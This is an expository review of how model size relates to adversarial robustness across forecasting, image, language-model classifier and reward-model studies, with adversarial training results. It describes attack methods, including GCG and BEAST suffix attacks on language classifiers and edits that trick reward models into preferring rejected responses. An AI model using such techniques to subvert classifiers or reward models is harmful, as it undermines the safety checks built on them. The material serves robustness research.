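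The rise in vulnerability with size that PGD presumably showed in TimeMoE is therefore weak evidence. SimBA was the stronger attack on the 50M version, so its results are probably the better guide to this family, and they showed no clear relation between size and vulnerability across the families. Masking also affects how TimeMoE compares with other designs. TimeMoE has the lowest mean RED of the four models under PGD, but taking the stronger of the two attacks on each dataset would put it at 0.77, above UniTS at about 0.47. The May 2025 abstract listed structural sparsity, the use of only part of a network for each input, as a design that may improve robustness. The abstract that Zhang and colleagues published in December doesn't mention it.

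### What would a clean test need?

To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train the models themselves, using the same data, recipe and maximum input length for every size. They would also need to add parameters in only one way at a time, since extra layers and extra experts can each interfere with gradients. Testing five sizes would be far more informative than testing two, since chance would produce a steady rise through all five only one time in 120.

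Each size also needs several training runs from different random starts. Reversals between sizes occur even in the Pythia language models, whose developers kept the training data the same, and with a single run per size we can't tell whether a reversal is due to chance. Puigcerver and colleagues reported no error bars, saying their results were fairly stable across settings. A large laboratory could have repeated their runs, since pretraining the 32-expert model took 54.9 core-days on Google's AI chips, or less than two days on the 32 cores they used.

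The results should include the clean error, the error under attack and RED for every run. If a larger model has both a higher RED and a higher error under attack, its higher RED can't be due to its better clean forecasts. If only its RED is higher, the attack has reduced its accuracy advantage, but it still forecasts more accurately at that attack budget.

Finally, the attack has to work about equally well on every size. Researchers can run PGD for longer, from several random starts, and keep the most harmful perturbation for each input, then check whether SimBA with a large query budget finds anything worse. They should also raise the perturbation budget until a working attack would ruin any forecast. If the damage stops growing well before that point, the gradients are probably a poor guide for the attack, and the PGD score for that model is only a lower limit on its vulnerability.

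## Do larger image models show the same pattern?

Image models mostly don't show the pattern that Zhang and colleagues reported for forecasters. Gradient-based attacks gave mixed results, with larger models harder to attack in some experiments and the smallest models hardest to attack in others. In black-box tests, where Zhang and colleagues saw no clear effect of size, larger image models usually did better than smaller ones of the same family. The models below are undefended unless otherwise noted.

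### Gradient-based attacks at small budgets

In an early comparison, *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) attacked vision transformers and ResNets. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence, while ResNets scan it with small filters. The transformers had 86 million or 307 million parameters, and the ResNets had from 23 million to 965 million. The attacker had the model's weights and could move each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, up or down by at most 1 (an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255).

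Larger image models tended to be more robust, the opposite of the trend in forecasting models. Among models pretrained on 300 million images, accuracy under the single-step Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) rose almost steadily with size. Under PGD, the gains shrank once models passed about 300 million parameters.

Part of this advantage may have existed before the attack. Bhojanapalli and colleagues plotted accuracy rather than attack success rate, and accuracy under attack depends partly on how many clean images the model classifies correctly. Their PGD attack was also weak. It took eight steps, each an eighth of a grey level, so a pixel that started at its original value could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. A longer attack might have changed the ranking.

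Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, avoided the problem with clean accuracy by using 1,000 images that every model classified correctly. They attacked vision transformers with 49 million, 87 million and 304 million parameters, and the most robust size depended on the attack:

| Attack | Budget | Most robust size |
|---|---|---|
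| PGD, ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 49M |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | average over 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 | 49M |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ | 1/255 | 304M |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 87M and 304M |
| Carlini–Wagner, ℓ₂ | searches for a small perturbation | 304M |
| PGD, ℓ₁ (the sum of all changes) | 400 | 304M |

AutoAttack runs two gradient-based attacks and one query-based attack on each image. Carlini–Wagner is the white-box attack that ZOO imitates with estimated slopes.

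For a given norm and budget, the strongest attack is usually the best guide to a model's robustness. AutoAttack is much stronger than FGSM, so the ℓ∞ results at small budgets lean towards the smallest model, as Zhang and colleagues' finding would predict. But even there, robustness didn't fall steadily with size, and the 87M model did worse than the 304M one under PGD. The ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ results favour the largest model, so this family shows no general relation between size and robustness.

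### Why large budgets hide the effect of size

When Aldahdooh and colleagues raised the PGD budget to 4/255, the smallest, middle and largest models misclassified 99.9%, 99.5% and 98.8% of the images. The largest model was now the most robust, but it misclassified only 11 fewer images per 1,000 than the smallest. Because of this floor effect, in which accuracy can't fall below zero, the scores no longer show which model was easier to attack once an attack succeeds on nearly every image for every model.

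A more recent experiment had the same problem. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked three sizes of DINOv2, an image model that developers use as a backbone, a fixed component that turns images into features for other tasks. They tested ViT-S (21 million parameters), ViT-B (86 million) and ViT-L (300 million). The task was to rank photographs so that those showing the same Oxford landmark as a query photograph came first. On clean images, mean average precision (100% for a perfect ranking) was 84.5% for ViT-S, 88.2% for ViT-B and 88.9% for ViT-L.

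Accuracy fell to 0.46% for all three models under 50 steps of PGD with a perturbation budget of 3/255. Two other gradient-based attacks left no model above 1.6%. Belousov and colleagues conclude that "larger capacity alone offers no protection". That is true at this budget, but the models could still differ greatly in the smallest perturbation needed to break them.

Suppose that the smallest perturbation needed to fool a classifier varies evenly across the test images, from 0.1/255 to 0.5/255 for a small model and from 0.2/255 to 1/255 for a larger one. Fooling the larger model then takes perturbations twice as large on average. At a perturbation budget of 0.4/255, a perfect attack would succeed on 75% of images for the small model and 25% for the large one. At any budget of 1/255 or more, it would succeed on every image for both, so the models would appear equally vulnerable.

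Researchers can avoid this by testing several budgets small enough that the attack fails on some images. They can also avoid choosing a budget by searching for the smallest harmful perturbation for each image and comparing the typical sizes across models. In the example, this would show the factor of two directly. But the search has to work equally well on every model, because a poor search overstates the perturbation needed.

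Forecasting studies are less exposed to floor effects. A forecast can always get worse, so RED can keep rising after a classifier's accuracy would have reached zero. A large attack budget that hides the effect of size in image models may therefore still reveal it in forecasters. For this reason, the failure of all three DINOv2 sizes at 3/255 is weak evidence against the trend Zhang and colleagues reported.

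### DINOv2 backbones behind a defence

A defence can raise scores from near the minimum, but the comparison then measures the backbone and the defence together. Two studies compared the same three DINOv2 sizes this way and got opposite results.

Khan and Krawczyk (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, tested a system that looks for defects in manufactured objects. The system stores DINOv2's features for every patch of a few normal images (four in this comparison). It scores each patch of a new image by its distance from the most similar stored patch, so a scratch gets a high score because it is unlike any of the stored patches.

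The gradient of this score is a poor guide for an attack because the nearest stored patch can change abruptly as the image changes. Khan and Krawczyk therefore trained a small network to predict the distances and ran 20 steps of PGD through that network and DINOv2, with a budget of 8/255. Their defence takes the median score of eight slightly shifted copies of the image and also passes the features through another small network trained to undo perturbations.

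Belousov and colleagues used a simpler defence called dithering, which reduces each colour channel to a few levels (three in the results below) and spreads each rounding error over neighbouring pixels. The attack in these results is SIA, which averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation is more likely to survive such processing.

| DINOv2 size | Landmark retrieval with dithering, SIA at 3/255 | Defect detection with defence, PGD at 8/255 | Defect location with defence, PGD at 8/255 |
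|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, 21–22M | 72.0 | 76.2 | 64.4 |
| ViT-B, 86M | 82.8 | 68.0 | 51.3 |
| ViT-L, 300–304M | 88.9 | 69.8 | 46.1 |

All the scores are percentages, and higher is better. The detection score is the chance that the system ranks a random defective image above a random normal one, so guessing would give 50%. The location score measures how well the system marks the defective regions.

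Khan and Krawczyk suggest that larger backbones amplify small input changes as these pass through more layers, but their own results fit this poorly. ViT-S and ViT-B both have 12 layers and differ in width, yet the detection score's entire drop occurred between these two models, as did 13 of the 18 points lost in the location score. ViT-L has 24 layers, and its detection score was slightly higher than ViT-B's.

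ViT-S's lead may have other causes. Khan and Krawczyk note that an earlier study found ViT-S the best choice for this kind of detector even on clean images, so some of the gap may be unrelated to attacks. They also kept most of the defence's settings the same for every size, which could favour the backbone they built it around.

The PGD attack in the size comparison ignored the defence. When Khan and Krawczyk ran an attack that took the defence into account, ViT-S's detection score fell from 76.2% to 67.1%, below the scores of both larger backbones under the ordinary attack. The larger backbones might have fallen just as far, but the size comparison used only the ordinary attack. Without any defence, PGD lowered ViT-S's score to 25.8%, so the attacked system usually ranked normal images as more suspicious than defective ones. There are no undefended PGD scores for the larger backbones.

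The dithering results have similar limits. Dithering itself affected larger backbones less, lowering scores on clean images by 7.3 points for ViT-S and only 0.3 for ViT-L. The attack then lowered ViT-S's score by about five more points and didn't lower ViT-L's. The larger model therefore had an advantage under attack, but the perturbation wasn't designed to account for dithering. An attack built for ViT-L with dithering in place might do much more damage.

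Neither study shows how size affects an undefended DINOv2 model. Khan and Krawczyk's result is in the same direction as the forecasting trend but gives it little support.

### A larger language model behind the same image encoder

LLaVA is a vision-language model that answers questions about images. An encoder converts the image into features, and a language model processes those features along with the question. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of LLaVA that used the same encoder but had language models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

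At a budget of 8/255, the 13B version scored higher than the 7B version on all six test sets under FGSM, but it had also done so before the attack. Under AutoPGD, a stronger form of PGD, each version scored higher on three sets. Two of the 13B version's three wins are doubtful, because ordinary PGD lowered its scores on those sets more than AutoPGD did. If we take the more harmful of PGD and AutoPGD for each model and test set, the 13B version clearly leads only on one set of general questions about images (33.6 against 26.7), while the 7B version leads on both captioning sets.

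The paper's results at 4/255 and 16/255 can't settle this question. At 4/255, the 7B and 13B versions have identical PGD scores to two decimal places on all six test sets, and the 13B version's FGSM scores are identical to its clean scores. At 16/255, several of the 13B version's figures match the 7B version's, but with the PGD and AutoPGD scores swapped. Separate runs on different models would be unlikely to produce such matches, so these are probably copying errors.

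Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the larger language model doesn't help because the attack has already corrupted the features it receives. If so, the encoder's size may matter more than the whole system's, but this comparison didn't test that because it kept the encoder fixed.

### Black-box tests that don't search for weaknesses

The clearest evidence that larger image models are more robust comes from Zimmerli and colleagues, who tested 36 classifiers on six categories of altered image, including geometric masks drawn over the picture and artistic versions of familiar objects. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with an attack success rate 13.4 percentage points lower, averaged over the six categories.

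Larger models usually train on more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

attack success rate (%) = 137.67 − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters) − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images)

By this estimate, ten times the parameters lowers the attack success rate by 12.5 points, while ten times the training data lowers it by only half a point. The pattern also holds within the DINOv2 family, whose four sizes share the same training images. Attacks on the largest DINOv2 model, which has 1.14 billion parameters, succeeded 10.3% of the time, the lowest rate among all 36 models.

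But size explains only part of the differences. The formula based on size alone predicts about 20% for that model, nearly twice the actual figure, and 42% for ResNet-50, which came close to 50%. The combined formula also gives extra parameters the same benefit whatever the amount of training data. In a similar test that used one of the same sets of corrupted images, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger vision transformers were more robust when pretrained on 300 million images, but not when trained on 1.3 million.

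More importantly, none of the six categories involves an attacker who searches for a particular model's weaknesses. A large model may recognise a fox behind a translucent pattern because it has learned what foxes look like in many conditions, and still be easy to fool with a small, carefully chosen perturbation. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work, so their trend doesn't contradict the one in forecasters under PGD. Their experiments don't test the query-based finding either.

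### Query-based attacks on convolutional networks

In *From Attack to Defense*, Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) tested convolutional networks, the class of filter-based image models that includes ResNets, against attacks that adapt to the model. They ran SimBA, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. The last two use only the model's final label. They start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

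Instead of setting one budget and counting successes, Juraev and colleagues measured how much each attack had changed the image when it succeeded. Their noise score is 1 minus a standard measure of similarity between two images, so 0 means that the images are identical and a higher score means that the model was harder to fool. This avoids the floor effect. The scores below are averages over 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all the models classified correctly:

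| Model | Parameters | SimBA | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 143.7M | 0.035 | 0.024 | 0.027 |
| ResNet-152 | 60.2M | 0.039 | 0.055 | 0.062 |
| Inception V3 | 27.2M | 0.038 | 0.058 | 0.071 |
| Xception | 22.9M | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.088 |
| DenseNet | 14.1M | 0.036 | 0.081 | 0.091 |
| GoogLeNet | 6.6M | 0.045 | 0.081 | 0.088 |
| MobileNet V2 | 3.5M | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
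| ShuffleNet V2 | 2.3M | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

Parameter count is a poor predictor of how easily these image models are fooled. VGG-19 has about 41 times as many parameters as MobileNet V2, but the two label-only attacks needed slightly less noise to fool VGG-19. The models that took the most noise to fool had parameter counts in the middle of the range.

Juraev and colleagues reached the same conclusion by sorting the models into light, middle and heavy groups. They put DenseNet in the heavy group, although by their own count it has fewer parameters than two of the three middle models. Moving it to the middle group strengthens their conclusion. Under HopSkipJump, the middle group's average lead over the heavy group grows from 0.074 against 0.053 to 0.076 against 0.040. (The paper is also inconsistent about which DenseNet it tested, giving the parameter count for the 169-layer version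 and the noise scores for a 161-layer one.)

These eight models differ in design as well as size. Within the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families, Juraev and colleagues found that versions with more layers, which also have more parameters, generally took more noise to fool. On one photograph of an airship, for example, HopSkipJump needed a noise score of 8.4% to fool ResNet-18, 16.3% for ResNet-50 and 28.6% for ResNet-152. A fourth attack, which uses an evolutionary method to generate perturbations, succeeded less often on deeper models and used more queries.

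Zhang and colleagues also tested different sizes within families, so these results can be compared with their black-box finding. Unlike in that finding, larger models in the ResNet, VGG and DenseNet families did better fairly consistently. The trend broke down on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, where the deepest networks were also not the most accurate.

The limits on the number of rounds may explain part of the trend. HopSkipJump stopped after 20 rounds, and the Boundary Attack after 1,000. Both start far from the original image and move towards it, so if they progress more slowly on deep networks, they will stop with more noise left, even if a much smaller perturbation exists. SimBA starts at the original image and moves away from it, so it doesn't have this problem. Repeating the label-only attacks with ten times as many rounds would show whether the deeper networks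 keep their advantage.

### The same models with and without gradients

Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested their vision transformers with black-box attacks, so their study is the closest image counterpart to Zhang and colleagues' contrast. They conclude that adding attention blocks, the repeated layers of a transformer, makes a model more robust to transfer attacks but not to white-box attacks. The success rate also fell with size in a test that mixed each image's colour channels without using the model, from 22.6% for the 49M model to 15.2% for the 87M and 12.5% for the 304M. A label-only attack with 2,000 queries succeeded less often on the 64M version of T2T-ViT, another transformer design, than on the 22M version.

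The two studies found different effects of size under each kind of attack, but in both, larger models compared less favourably with smaller ones when the attacker had the gradients. In forecasters, larger models did worse than smaller ones under PGD and about equally well under SimBA. In vision transformers, larger models had no consistent advantage under white-box attacks and a clearer one under black-box attacks.

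The transfer results are the weakest part of this parallel. A transfer attack can fail because the surrogate is unlike the target, and a 304M model may have had no close match among the surrogates. An attacker with a better surrogate could fool it as easily as the smaller models.

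## Do larger language models show the same pattern?

When classifying text, larger language models are often harder to attack than smaller ones, though not reliably, so they don't show the forecasting pattern. The trend looks much the same whether or not the attacker has the gradients. The comparisons below mostly use classifiers, such as spam filters, because each text has a right answer, which makes it clear when an attack has succeeded.

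### How gradients guide attacks on text

A forecaster's input is a list of numbers, and an attacker can raise or lower each one by any small amount. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't move partway between them. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, note that text has no equivalent of the imperceptible noise that attackers add to images.

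Gradients still help an attacker somewhat. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But the conversion from text to tokens has no derivative, as *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) points out, so an attacker can't compute a gradient with respect to the text itself.

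Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.5, −0.2). Swapping in a token with the embedding (3, 1) changes the embedding by (2, 1), so the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. For a token at (2, −1), the predicted rise is 0.7. But gradients are reliable only for tiny changes, and these are large. The actual rises might be 0.1 and 0.6, and the attacker can find this out only by running the model on both versions.

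A gradient-guided attack on text is therefore partly trial and error, like a black-box attack. The attacker uses the gradient to shortlist swaps and the model's outputs to choose which one to keep. This makes white-box and black-box attacks more alike for text than for forecasts or images, so we should expect model size to affect them more similarly.

### Pythia and Qwen2.5

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared the widest range of model sizes. They turned two families of language models into classifiers by replacing the final layer and training each model on 20,000 examples per task. The Pythia classifiers ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. All the Pythia models were pretrained on the same text, which removes one common confound when comparing their sizes.

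The six tasks were to detect spam, judge whether a film review is positive, pick the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, pick the more harmless of two, check whether two passwords match, and say which of two words is longer. Qwen2.5 was tested on only the first four.

In all three attacks, the attacker adds a few tokens to the end of the text:

- **GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient)** is a white-box attack that uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and keeps the best of those it tries.
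- **RandomToken** is a black-box attack that tries random endings until one works.
- **BEAST** is a black-box attack that builds an ending one token at a time, keeping the few most promising versions at each step.

The attacks had similar query budgets on the spam, film review and password tasks, where GCG and RandomToken could each try up to 1,280 endings per text and BEAST about 1,225. On the other three tasks, GCG had only a fifth as many trials. Howe and colleagues report attack success rates rather than accuracy under attack, so differences in clean accuracy don't distort the comparison.

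The effect of size under GCG depended on the task. On film reviews, the attack's median success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest Pythia model to under 20% on the largest. On spam, it rose between the 123.7M model and the 6.7B model, which is more than 50 times as large. On the word-length task, larger models were no more robust. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam, and helpfulness showed no obvious trend.

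The black-box attacks gave similarly mixed trends. The results therefore didn't differ by access to gradients as they did for forecasting models, where Zhang and colleagues found a trend under the gradient-based attack PGD but none under the black-box attack SimBA.

Some of the unevenness is probably random. In an earlier post on the Pythia models, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), Howe, Zając and colleagues also fine-tuned versions saved during the last 3% of pretraining. Changing the version or the random seed could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold. If forecasting models vary as much, comparing two TimesFM models that differ 2.5-fold in size, or two TimeMoE models that differ fourfold, can't reliably show an effect of size.

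### Other families under gradient-guided attacks

An older study also found that the effect of size varies by task. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned three families of models and used gradients to choose words to replace with similar ones. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, for the smallest and largest model they tested in each family:

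| Family | Film reviews | Short film-review extracts | Paraphrase detection | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 60M and 11B | 84.9 → 66.0 | 73.0 → 76.7 | 95.9 → 92.0 | 58.1 → 15.3 |
| OPT, 125M and 13B | 23.0 → 15.0 | 15.9 → 18.5 | 21.8 → 11.6 | 25.9 → 18.1 |
| Llama, 7B and 13B | 13.5 → 13.0 | 15.3 → 15.7 | 11.0 → 11.9 | 21.6 → 17.7 |

The larger model was harder to attack in eight of the 12 comparisons. (The figure of 15.3% seems to be an error, because the accuracies Yang and colleagues report before and after the attack imply about 8%, which would make the drop even larger.) The sizes in between often broke the trend. On the short extracts, for example, attack success against T5 peaked at 94.0% on the 770M model. Model family mattered more than size on most tasks. The smallest OPT model was much harder to attack than the largest T5 model on every task except news topics.

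### How attack success grows with compute

Howe and colleagues also found that, for every model size, attack success rose smoothly with the compute the attacker used. Larger Pythia models took more rounds of attack to reach a given success rate, while the Qwen2.5 models all took about the same number. Each round also takes more compute on a larger model, because the attacker has to run that model.

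They summarised the relationship with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀( p / (1 − p) ) = a · log₁₀(C) + b

Here p is the success rate, C is the compute used, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. If a is 0.5, using 100 times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10, which would raise a success rate of 10% to 53%. If a is 0.25, the success rate would rise only to 26%. A model with a lower a is therefore better at withstanding an attacker who uses a lot of compute.

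The slope a usually fell as models grew, but on spam, in both families, it fell with size under GCG and rose under BEAST. On this task, extra compute therefore helped an attacker with gradients less against larger models and helped one without gradients more, which is the reverse of the forecasting pattern. Access to gradients probably doesn't explain the difference, because RandomToken is also a black-box attack and its slope on the Pythia models generally fell with size.

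### Adversarial training with scale

The classifiers so far had no adversarial training. Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers on attacked texts. In each round, they attacked 200 more texts and then trained the model on a mix of 1,000 clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, this cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and longer training brought it below 5% for models of every size.

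Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but they used more compute. Those that started with an advantage kept it but did not extend it. Size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. After training against GCG attacks that placed tokens at the end of the text, larger models kept most of their robustness when the attacker inserted the tokens 90% of the way through. Smaller models improved more slowly, and some stopped improving. No model of any size reliably withstood tokens placed at the start.

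The results for training on a weak attack are less clear. When Howe and colleagues trained models against RandomToken and tested them against GCG, the attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. A year earlier, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* had reported that only the larger models gained protection.

Attackers still had the advantage over developers at every size tested. If a developer doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, an attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling theirs. The compute needed for an attack rose with model size, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the models they trained.

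### Black-box attacks on credibility classifiers

Przybyła and colleagues created BODEGA, a benchmark for testing classifiers that flag unreliable content. They compared four classifiers: a BiLSTM (a small recurrent network with about 1 million parameters), BERT (an early pretrained language model), and the 2B and 7B versions of Google's Gemma. They ran eight attacks, most of which replace words or characters. The attacker could see the classifier's confidence score but not its weights, and could make unlimited queries.

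The BODEGA score for each text is zero if the attack fails. If it succeeds, the score is the product of two similarities between the original and the altered text, one for meaning and one for spelling. A high average therefore means that the attacks often succeeded with small changes. The table shows the average score of the best attack on each task when the attacker tried to get misleading content past a classifier that had caught it:

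| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Mean | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

On fact checking, the best attack on Gemma 7B scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT (0.52 against 0.41). Przybyła and colleagues conclude that newer and more accurate language models are not less vulnerable, and suggest that smaller ones may be the better choice where attacks are likely. But Gemma 7B has the lowest mean attack score of the four models, because it was by far the hardest to attack on hyperpartisan news. The best attack on Gemma 7B for that task also needed about 2,300 queries per text, compared with about 750 for BERT.

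The BiLSTM, the smallest model, was the most vulnerable on every task. These differences conflict with the claim that black-box robustness doesn't change with size, but size may not be the cause. The BiLSTM had no pretraining, and the Gemma models were fine-tuned with a less resource-intensive method than BERT. Comparing the two Gemma models comes closest to Zhang and colleagues' comparisons within model families. In the table, the 7B version was harder to attack on two tasks and easier on the other two, which fits their finding of no consistent effect under black-box attacks.

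### Reward models with and without gradients

A 2026 comparison tested the same three models with and without gradients. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked reward models, which score a chatbot's responses so that developers can train it to give better ones. The attacker edits a response that people had rejected until it scores higher than the one they chose. The table gives the success rate in per cent, with the average number of editing steps in brackets:

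| Attack | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 86.3 (230) | 68.3 (308) | 88.0 (166) |
| Random edits to characters and words | 86.0 (198) | 57.3 (347) | 84.0 (215) |
| Swaps suggested by another language model | 95.0 (111) | 89.7 (180) | 93.7 (118) |

The 3B model was the hardest to attack by all three methods, so the relationship between size and robustness had the same shape with and without gradients. The step counts slightly resemble the forecasting result, in that the number of steps fell by 28% between the 1B and 8B models with gradients but rose by 6% to 9% without them. This is weak evidence, because there was only one model of each size and the 3B model broke the trend.

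These attacks were much more thorough than those of Howe and colleagues, testing up to about 131,000 versions of each text. Against a search model that Tamber and colleagues had trained to resist random edits, attacks succeeded 9% of the time with up to about 8,000 trials and 78% of the time with up to about 131,000. Comparing model sizes using only attacks with few trials could therefore be misleading.

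In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) report a benefit from size, but for a different kind of attack. They gave 21 language models a few labelled examples in the prompt and flipped some of the labels. Among the Qwen2.5 models, tolerance for wrong labels rose with size up to 3B, then fell slightly at 7B. They defined tolerance as the share of flipped labels at which accuracy stays above 70%, so a model that is more accurate to begin with has more room to fall. Across all 21 models, tolerance correlated with clean accuracy at 0.90. The test used neither gradients nor a search for harmful changes, so it provides little evidence about either half of the forecasting result.

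### Attacks on embeddings

An attacker with the weights can avoid the problem of discrete text by changing the embeddings directly. PGD then works as it does on a forecaster, because each number in an embedding can change by any amount. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) takes this approach and treats the language model as a classifier with continuous inputs, whose classes are possible continuations of the text.

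Attacks on embeddings could test whether discrete text explains the difference between language models and forecasters. If larger language models were more vulnerable than smaller ones when the attacker could change embeddings, but not when the attacker could only swap tokens, the need to choose real tokens would be a likely reason for the difference. None of the comparisons of classifiers or reward models above included an attack on embeddings.

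The perturbation budget would need to account for embedding length. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the attacker could change the same 128 readings for forecasters of every size. Larger language models usually have longer embeddings, so the attacker can change more numbers per token. An ℓ∞ budget, which limits each number separately, would then allow a larger total change to the larger model's input, and that alone could make the model look more vulnerable.

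A successful attack on embeddings also doesn't mean that any real text would have the same effect. An altered embedding usually matches no token, and *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) lists as an open question how such changes translate into text. Someone who can only type text into a model may be unable to exploit a weakness that PGD finds in its embeddings.

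## Does adversarial training change the effect of size?

Adversarial training does change the effect of size, at least for image classifiers. When developers train classifiers on attacked images, the larger ones usually resist gradient-based attacks better than the smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues reported the opposite trend for forecasters, and the results for undefended image models are less consistent.

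Adversarial training changes, in part, what researchers can measure. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard run by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks defended classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images they label correctly under attack. It also includes one undefended model for comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that model labels 94.78% of clean images correctly but none under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. At this budget, undefended models of different sizes would probably all score at or near zero, which would hide any difference between them. Adversarial training raises the scores enough for a difference to appear.

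### Why extra capacity should help

Labelling attacked images correctly as well as clean ones usually takes a more complicated boundary between the classes.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. Class A has examples at (0, 1) and (4, 1), and class B has one at (2, 0). A horizontal line at a height of 0.5 separates the classes, so a model limited to straight boundaries can classify every example correctly. If an attacker can move each number by up to 0.6, each example becomes a square of possible inputs. The squares don't overlap, so a correct boundary still exists, but it has to bend upwards over class B's square, which reaches up to 0.6, because class A's squares on either side reach down to 0.4.

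A larger model's ability to learn a curved decision boundary helps only when training penalises mistakes on attacked inputs. Ordinary training doesn't require a curved boundary, because a straight one already fits the examples.

Real networks may be short of capacity in this sense. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same design on ImageNet and found that the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images. We would expect this if fitting the attacked images used up capacity, but accuracy and robustness may also conflict for reasons unrelated to size, as some theorists have argued.

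### The same defended models with and without gradients

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested nine defended classifiers of several sizes from RobustBench against gradient-based and black-box attacks. The attacks changed each colour value in ImageNet photographs by at most 4/255. RobustBench generally rejects defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each prediction, which makes gradient masking less likely to distort the comparison.

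Djilani and colleagues used AutoAttack as the white-box test. It includes Square, a query-based attack that changes random square regions of the image. They also ran 14 black-box attacks separately. Of these, Square and SignFlip use only queries, TREMBA and BASES combine queries with surrogate models, and the other ten are transfer attacks.

Adversarial training stopped most of the black-box attacks. Against an undefended ResNet-50, TREMBA succeeded 90% of the time and BASES 81%. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, all 13 attacks in this first test succeeded less than 17% of the time.

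The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for the seven models that allow a comparison by size:

| Model | Parameters | AutoAttack | Square | SignFlip | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7M | 50.53 | 20.58 | 4.60 | 4.06 | 2.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6M | 43.84 | 16.05 | 4.29 | 3.56 | 2.83 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 68.9M | 42.87 | 15.09 | 3.79 | 3.22 | 2.35 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6M | 28.01 | 8.90 | 1.63 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
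| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8M | 25.95 | 8.56 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 1.16 |
| Swin-B | 87.8M | 27.14 | 8.71 | 1.28 | 1.14 | 0.96 |
| Swin-L | 196.5M | 25.98 | 8.65 | 1.65 | 1.25 | 1.26 |

The three ResNets had the same standard adversarial training. AutoAttack, Square, SignFlip and TREMBA all had lower success rates against the larger ones. Better clean accuracy can't explain this difference, because success rates don't reflect clean accuracy. Robust accuracy, which does, changed more with size, rising from 25.32% for ResNet-18 to 38.14% for WideResNet-50-2.

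From the smallest ResNet to the largest, the success rate of AutoAttack, which uses gradients, fell by 7.7 percentage points. The success rate of Square, which doesn't use them, fell by 5.5 points. Square's relative drop was larger, at 27% compared with 15% for AutoAttack, so whether size had more effect on AutoAttack or Square depends on whether we compare absolute or relative drops.

The ConvNeXt and Swin models had longer training, pretraining and more varied images. Moving from the base (B) to the large (L) version lowered AutoAttack's success rate by 2.1 points for ConvNeXt and 1.2 for Swin. Djilani and colleagues conclude that the increase in size had no effect on black-box attacks.

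### How much a flat black-box result reveals

Black-box attacks succeeded about as often on larger ConvNeXt and Swin models as on smaller ones, even though the larger models were harder to attack with gradients. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear effect of size in black-box tests of forecasters, but the larger forecasters were generally easier to attack with gradients. Black-box success can therefore stay flat whether larger models are harder or easier to attack with gradients, so a flat result is weak evidence about the models themselves.

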